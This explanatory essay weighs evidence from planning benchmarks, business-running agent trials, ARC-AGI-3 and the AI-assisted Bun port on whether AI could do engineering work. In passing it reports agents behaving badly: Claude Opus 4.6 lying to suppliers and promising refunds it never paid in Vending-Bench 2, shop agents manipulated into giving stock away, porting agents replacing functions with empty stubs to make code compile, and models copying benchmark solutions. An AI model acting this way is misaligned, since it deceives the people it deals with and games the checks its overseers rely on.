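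The point about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right. Output limits explain only the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles, since ten disks take just 1,023 moves and the models Apple tested were already failing at about that size. But a small error rate could account for much of that earlier failure. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right has a 0.6% chance of completing 1,023 without a mistake, which would look like a sudden collapse on a graph. MAKER later completed a 20-disk puzzle with a weaker model by requesting one move at a time. The Apple results are therefore poor evidence that 2025 models could not plan, although they are good evidence that the models could not carry out long procedures in one go.

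### Frontier models against classical planners

There is now much stronger evidence against the original objection. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) first tested models from 2025 and later added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight areas from an international planning competition. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

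| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (older classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models may have seen similar puzzles in training. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it could often identify four of the eight areas from their structure, even when every name was random. It never identified the other four, yet randomising the names there reduced the number of tasks it solved only from 141 to 134. Recognising old puzzles therefore does not explain most of its success.

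Gemini's lead over the classical planners is less solid than it looks from the totals. Using the best of the three classical planners for each area would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did, although nobody would know in advance which planner to choose. Gemini did best on tasks that repeat the same pattern of actions, such as making and serving sandwiches. In Rovers, where several vehicles divide up sampling, photography and radio transmission, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. Sharing engineers, prototypes and test equipment across a pump project is probably more like Rovers than like making sandwiches.

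The model also used far more computing power. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A company that can write its problem in PDDL has little reason to pay for a language model to solve it, but the results matter for the many problems nobody has written in PDDL.

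Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan and did not test for the shortest (optimal) one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues did so in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), using Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. They write in their summary that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but their detailed results are weaker. On problems with 4 to 220 goal blocks, it found a valid plan for about 58% and the shortest plan for 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks instead of one, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

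The classical planners failed earlier in these tests, but they had only 60 seconds per problem. Most of the problems were also unusually simple. The shortest plan takes two steps for each block lying on top of a goal block, plus two for each goal block after the first, so a short program could produce it without any search. The study is therefore weak evidence about optimal planning in general.

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan. This helps answer Kambhampati's argument about fixed computation. Each token still takes the same amount of computation, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a longer problem.

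### Why an October 2026 study found a large drop

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a result that seems to contradict all this. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems without changing the problems themselves. Success fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40% once all of them had been replaced. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

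The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024 without the reasoning training used for o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also capped its output at 2,048 tokens, whereas Gemini sometimes used more than 65,000 reasoning tokens on a single task with random names. The October study shows a weakness of an older model that had little room to reason, so the two studies do not conflict.

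Dividing each model's success rate with random names by its rate with normal names shows how the weakness has changed. The tests differ in difficulty, so these ratios are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Normal names | Random names | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34% | 2% | 6% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 98% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B (2024) | 68% | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 57% | 42% | 74% |
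| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 68% | 64% | 94% |

The October sample was small, and the uncertainty ranges for its two percentages overlap slightly. Even so, companies that use cheaper models should take the result seriously, because an engineering firm's part numbers and in-house abbreviations may be as meaningless to such a model as random strings.

### What the puzzles leave out

In Blocksworld the goal is exact, every fact is known, and an action always has its described effect. A pump project has none of these advantages. The hospital may not know how much battery life it needs. A supplier may deliver late, the budget may shrink, and a prototype may fail for reasons nobody understands yet. The team has to notice such changes before it can revise the plan.

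PlanBench includes a replanning test, in which something unexpected happens halfway through a plan. GPT-4 found a working new plan in 48% of cases. But the prompt described exactly what had changed, so the model did not have to discover that its old plan no longer worked.

Engineers also have to recognise when no plan can work. If the hospital wants a pump that is lighter than the battery it requires, an engineer should say so instead of designing one. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld problems that they had made impossible. It correctly labelled 27% as impossible and gave a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54%. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. Corrêa and colleagues counted only the tasks that a system solved, so their tests do not show whether newer models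 are better at this.

### Agents that run a business

Running a small shop has many of the features that the puzzles lack, and the result is measurable in money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each decision was easy, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens, so the model had to rely on stored notes to keep track of its business.

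Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Yet its worst run ended at $476, below where it started, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically an agent assumed an order had arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine, and then misread the cause. In one run, Claude concluded that it had closed the business and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's input filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

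In planning terms, the agent's record of the state no longer matched the world. The agent then chose actions whose preconditions were false, and more reasoning from the same record could not help. A formal planner given the wrong starting state would fail in the same way.

Andon Labs made the task harder in November 2025 with *Vending-Bench 2*. The simulation now lasts a year and includes suppliers that overcharge or go bankrupt, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated by calculation that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, about eight times Opus 4.6's result, but it did not test this figure with human players.

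Opus 4.6 made some of that money by promising refunds it did not pay and lying to suppliers to get lower prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it read them more literally than an honest shopkeeper would. Engineers also have to avoid reading requirements too literally, because a client who asks for the cheapest possible pump doesn't expect the team to falsify the test report.

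In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested AI at running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with people doing the physical work. In the first trial, Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. It could find unusual products and adapt to requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

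By December 2025 Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models, given the agent better records of stock, costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on similar models and evidently shared the same weakness.

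The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. In a separate trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and the shop lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the losses reflect its resistance to manipulation as much as its planning. A pump team rarely faces such manipulation from its own colleagues, although suppliers do press for better terms.

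All of these agents ran on models released by February 2026, so the results may well understate what systems can do by the end of the year. The agents did better with stock records and compulsory checks, which suggests that some of the early failures came from the harness rather than the model.

### Which form of the objection survives

The claim that language models cannot produce valid plans without outside help is now false for problems with complete written rules. The weaker claim that models depend on familiar names is still true of older ones, but barely true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither claim is a good reason to expect scaling to fail, since GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

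Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, failed on 126 of the 360 tasks, slightly more than Gemini's 115. But a classical planner that finds no plan returns nothing, while a language model can return a wrong plan that looks as good as a right one. This hardly matters where the rules exist in PDDL, because VAL can reject wrong plans in seconds. The pump's test schedule could work this way, with a model drafting the order of tests and a program checking it against the list of prototypes, equipment and deadlines.

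Nobody can write such a description for the whole project, because they would have to know in advance which supplier will fail, what the regulator will ask and which requirement the nurses forgot to mention. The strongest surviving objection is that agents have not shown they can keep an accurate picture of a changing situation for months, notice when it is wrong and revise the plan at reasonable cost. The shop trials support this objection but do not show that the limit is permanent. It affects work on the firmware less than work on the rest of the pump, because the agent can see from a test run right away that something has changed.

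## Learning during the work

An engineer who spends months on a project gets better at it. By the second year, someone on an infusion pump team might know that one supplier's tubing swells in the heat and that the test lab's climate chamber runs two degrees warm. A language model's parameters normally don't change with use, however long it is used.

A language model predicts the next piece of text using its weights, the parameters set in training, and its context, the text in its input. Developers stop changing the weights before release, so anything the model learns on the job has to be in the context. Critics doubt that a system can achieve continual learning, meaning lasting improvement after training, by changing the context alone.

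Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of this objection in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to help produce the show. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but it stayed at five because all he could do was reword the instructions. He compared this to teaching a child the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent the child away after each mistake and gave the next child written notes on what went wrong, no child would learn to play, however good the notes were.

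A reader argued in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that models are usually held back by something other than their inability to learn on the job. Agents were failing at software tasks that take people three hours, the reader reasoned, and nobody learns much on the job in three hours. This was a good answer in 2025, but it is weaker now that METR has measured 50% time horizons of 16 hours or more, meaning that models succeed about half the time at tasks that take people that long. People learn more during longer tasks.

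*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay from November 2025 originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The essay also argues that having a skill includes adapting when conditions change, and cites some top players' conjecture that they learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

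AlphaStar is a poor guide to how many examples an LLM needs, because it started with no general knowledge. The essay also claimed that no LLM had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict this.

These arguments combine three claims:

- Nothing a model learns in use lasts.
- Models need far more examples than people do.
- What they learn transfers poorly to new situations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

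Learning quickly and retaining what was learned are separate abilities. A model could master an unfamiliar machine in ten minutes and retain nothing the next day. A model that updated its weights every night could still be useless on a pump project if it needed a thousand failed prototypes to learn what an engineer learns from one.

### What can stand in for lasting learning

The simplest substitute is a long context. The harness puts the full record of the work in the model's input, so the model has the exact wording of every requirement and test result and can use a new fact immediately. But the context window is limited. A full run of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, could take more than 20 million tokens, over 100 times the 175,000-token window that OpenAI used in the ARC-AGI-3 tests described below. Long inputs also require a lot of computation, because standard attention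 compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. And new models don't always handle long inputs better. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had got worse at long-context reasoning.

When the context window is full, the harness can drop the oldest text or have the model summarise it (compaction). It can also store notes and documents outside the model and search them for passages relevant to the current step (retrieval). Notes carry over to a new model, and people can read and correct them. But they omit whatever nobody thought to write down, such as how a good seal feels when it seats. A search also finds a warning only if something in the current step resembles it.

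Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a company's own material D:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; D)

L is the loss on D, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The training program repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning suits habits that are hard to write as rules, such as the way a firm structures its firmware. It is much worse at teaching a model about a single event, and training on new material can damage the model's older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A company also has to repeat fine-tuning whenever it moves to a new base model. A pump manufacturer may have 20 past designs to train on, when it needs thousands. Reinforcement learning could use the manufacturer's firmware tests as a score, but no test will quickly show whether the team chose the right plastic.

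Researchers have also updated weights while a model is in use. In test-time training, the software briefly trains the network on the few worked examples that come with a problem, and typically on variants of them, before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports results on the foundation's two earlier benchmarks of puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The technique scored 53.5% on the first benchmark in 2024. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition on the harder second benchmark with 24%, using a small 4-billion-parameter model, test-time training and artificially generated puzzles.

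These results show that weight updates can help a model learn from a handful of examples. But such systems usually restore the original weights before the next puzzle, so the learning does not last. Large commercial models have since done far better on the second benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026 (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). These scores don't prove that the models learn faster, because their training may have included similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't mention it.

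### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

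The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and a is the number the AI took, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking costs nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, finishing only the first level at human efficiency earns 6.7%. The best score at release was 0.50%, which means that the models of March barely got past the first levels.

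| Model (2026) | Set of games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
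| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The 25 public games are easier than the 55 semi-private ones, which the foundation does not publish.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one run from the September results in which Astra, using OpenAI's context management, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra recorded positions, rules and next moves in its own shorthand for each game. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

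This is strong evidence against the claim that models need too many examples, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. But Astra needed a vast amount of training beforehand, and it is expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize stresses that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. A pump prototype that leaks one day and not the next is harder to learn from.

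The results provide little evidence about lasting learning. Astra's weights stayed fixed, and the score depends on what a player learns within one game, not on whether earlier games improve its play in later ones.

It is harder to tell whether the skill transfers to other kinds of problem, because developers have known the format since March and could have trained for it. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, and found that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some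 ARC-AGI-3 games. One game is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but Ning's overall scores suggest that part of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that kind of game.

### Why the two harnesses divide opinion

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

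OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these settings, so a test without them measures a setup nobody uses. People also keep their train of thought between moves. An engineer who recorded her pressure readings but forgot after each one why she had taken it would seem slow to learn too.

ARC Prize uses a minimal harness because the test may otherwise measure the intelligence of whoever built the harness. It had good evidence for this. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that older models got nearly every public game right with a harness that had them write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the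 game. The ~99% score is self-reported, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, has since accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Critics still object to how people use the higher score. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

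Astra's results show how much its performance depends on memory. With OpenAI's context management, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With ARC Prize's harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" and only 62.7% at maximum effort. At "none" there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gap between 96.7% and 35.2% probably comes from how the harness handles the history.

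The lower score is therefore more useful for comparing models from different companies. The higher one better indicates what a manufacturer could buy, because the settings are general-purpose and commercially available. Both scores are evidence that the right context can make up for fixed weights over the length of a game, but people typically finish a game in a few minutes, and developing a pump takes years.

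### BuilderBench

ARC-AGI-3 has simple physics and a handful of controls. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a workshop, because an agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to build a given structure from cubes. The Princeton-led team designed 51 structures and classed 27 of those it tested as hard, because they can't be built just by picking up the cubes and putting them in place.

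One hard task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, 2 cm from its middle, and the first upper cube placed tends to fall off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle and support both upper cubes 0.8 cm past their centres. Other structures need counterweights or temporary scaffolding.

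The team tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their highest reasoning settings. Agents had either a single attempt or three attempts, with summaries they wrote themselves of what they had learned. Agents with summaries solved over 90% of the easy tasks on average. Of the 27 hard tasks, the best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved two, and nearly all the other agents solved none.

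The team found that agents failed in three main ways. They repeated the obvious approach instead of experimenting. They planned badly, for example by placing a cube where another already stood. They also rarely used fine movements such as nudging, which is less surprising because nobody had trained them to control a robot directly.

Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, reproduce some of Opus 4.6's summaries, which show how notes can fail as a substitute for learning. On the T, the agent wrote that each upper cube might steady the other, tried the same placement again, and ended with two of the three cubes in place and the third held in the air. On a packing task, it blamed its errors on one way of gripping the cubes without checking whether that was the cause. On another, it suspected an invisible support, although its first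 attempt had already shown that there was none. It realised its mistake during the second attempt, but then fell back on a plan that it had written would not fully work. In each case the agent carried a mistaken belief from its notes into the next attempt. An engineer who decides that the pump's seal is leaking needs to replace the seal to find out, because writing a clearer note would not test the diagnosis.

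The scores may well be out of date, since they cover models available in March 2026. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra reached 62.7% half a year later. Each model had one run per task, and the agents with summaries could see only their last five steps in detail. The trend on BuilderBench itself is unclear. An earlier *BuilderBench* project page, with 42 tasks, reported that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini had solved none of the tasks it showcased, so two out of 27 is at most a small improvement.

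### Architecture, training or product design

How long the objection will hold depends on which part of the system causes the problem. Part of the problem was product design. OpenAI tripled a score by changing two settings, and Project Vend's shop did better once the agent had better records of stock and customers. Companies can make such changes in months, and a pump manufacturer can make some of them itself, for example by recording the reason for each design decision in a form the agent can search.

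Weak exploration looks more like a training problem. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for testing a guess before relying on it, if a program can score the outcome. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months suggests that developers can make fast progress once they have a suitable set of games. For engineering, someone first has to build simulators realistic enough for models to practise in. One to three years seems plausible for models to learn to explore well in work like debugging a motor controller. It will take longer for products whose only real test is a year of use on hospital wards.

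In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that companies are training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time. He thinks this counts against the optimists, because the effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and AGI is not close if they won't. But the training could be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. Teaching a skill once may be cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately, and practice at exploring many environments may be what makes a model quick to learn the next one.

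Lasting change to the weights is the hardest part. The transformer itself does not prevent it, since training programs can adjust the weights at any time, but developers lack a method that turns a few unlabelled experiences into lasting skill without damaging older skills. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel forecast that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do. That December, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level kind might take another five to ten years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. These dates are one well-informed observer's judgement, and no measured trend supports them.

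Even with such a method, companies would have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. One set of weights now serves many customers, and running a separate, changing set for every project would cost more. A manufacturer would not want lessons from its unreleased pump to reach a competitor through a shared model. Changing the weights every night would also put earlier reliability tests out of date. For safety-critical work, an agent with fixed weights and good notes may therefore remain the better choice for some time after continual learning becomes possible.

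## Software engineering, the strongest case for the claim

Software suits language models better than any other branch of engineering. Public archives hold an enormous amount of code, often with a description of the problem each change was meant to solve, so models see many worked examples in training. Tests can score an attempt in minutes, providing rewards for reinforcement learning and feedback for agents. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so a team can undo a bad change before it ships.

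These conditions weaken several objections to scaling. Tests catch errors before they accumulate, and an agent with no memory of its earlier work can reread the code.

### The port of Bun

The proponents' best example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, and 11 days later the new version passed the complete test suite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

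Sumner has a stake in the result. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. But Bun is open source, so outsiders can inspect the code.

He wanted to move to Rust because Bun kept having memory bugs. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun's code sometimes released it twice, used it after release or never released it. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

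Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data stays in use, which Rust code has to make explicit. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers looked for faults and a fourth agent applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, which could have misled them, and they were told to assume that the change was wrong. Copies of one model may still share blind spots. In one case the reviewers found code that had compiled without errors but freed a block of memory it had passed to another library while that library was still using it.

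According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full draft took about two days, and none of it worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a task list. They then got Bun's basic commands running and worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

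The main check was the test suite, which Bun's team had written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite makes 1.39 million individual checks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, considers it an important reason agents could automate so much of the port. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

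Sumner himself chose the language, decided to convert everything at once and kept the existing architecture. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output. When something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before merging the code into the main version, he confirmed that the tests were really running.

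Without that supervision, the agents might have met the immediate target with code that did nothing. At list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original program.

### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions, or things the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but the Rust equivalent the agents chose removes both the check and the code inside it from the released program. One such check contained a step that the development server needed, so a feature worked in test builds but failed for users. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects needed more.

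Bun 1.4, the first stable version written in Rust, came out in August, about three months after the merge. The September release notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 as regressions in 1.4.0. One made web requests with short timeouts fail too early. The notes do not attribute these regressions to the port, and some may have other causes, since version 1.4 also added many features.

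By Sumner's count, the port also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, it cut memory use from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Prisma, a database company that runs Bun in production, reports that the old version passed a 900 MiB memory limit after about 96 rounds of a test script, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

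Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raised the main engineering objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. The later regressions show that he was right about the tests' limits. But the agents only had to preserve Bun's behaviour, and reviewers could compare each new file with the old one. Rust's compiler also rules out some kinds of bug that the tests had missed.

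Kelley has an opposing interest, since Bun had been a prominent user of his language, Zig. He argues that much of the reduction in Bun's size came from ordinary engineering that the team could have done in Zig, and he notes that Sumner gives no compile times for the new version. But he concedes that he had not thought the technology could produce such a port.

### Why new design is harder than a port

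The old program defined nearly everything the new one should do. A reviewer who was unsure how Bun should treat an odd input could find the answer in the Zig code. The test suite contained years of decisions about what users need. The division of labour also came mostly from the old program, because people had already split it into files that agents could translate separately.

A team writing firmware for a new pump has none of this. It must write the tests from the requirements, and if the requirements are wrong, firmware that passes every test will be wrong too. The Bun port is more like moving an existing pump's firmware to a new chip, and it is good evidence that agents could do much of that work quickly. But the port had 19 known regressions, and in a pump even one would be too many if it changed the dose. The fault that appeared only in released builds shows why the manufacturer would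 have to test the exact version it ships.

### How benchmark scores mislead in both directions

Most evidence about AI and software comes from benchmarks rather than finished products. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. One set of tests checks whether the problem is gone, and another checks that everything else still works.

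In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that material from its problems had got into models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

The reason was an audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate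 audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Many of these defects make models look worse than they are. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, so correct code fails. Some task descriptions leave out requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. But other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes and models look better than they are.

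The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests probably account for only some of these passes. The engineers found more weak tests than the agents did, but chose them as the main defect in just 9.4% of tasks. The model may also have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

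Code that passes even a sound test may not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) from SWE-bench Verified. The requests covered 95 problems in three projects, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

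Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the scores from the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

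Some changes broke other code or did not fully solve the problem, and others were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Such flaws matter to whoever changes the code later. For example, a pump's firmware could pass every test and still calculate the dose in two places, and an engineer who updated only one would create a dangerous fault.

The models had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments, and METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may well have narrowed. The problems were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, in which METR's staff reviewed the solutions. The same caution applies to METR's time horizons, which mostly rely on automatic scoring.

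### Measurements of developers at work

Studies of working developers avoid these scoring problems but disagree about how much AI helps. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

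METR began a follow-up in August 2025. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably tasks where AI would have helped a lot. METR therefore thought the true gain was larger, but could not measure it reliably.

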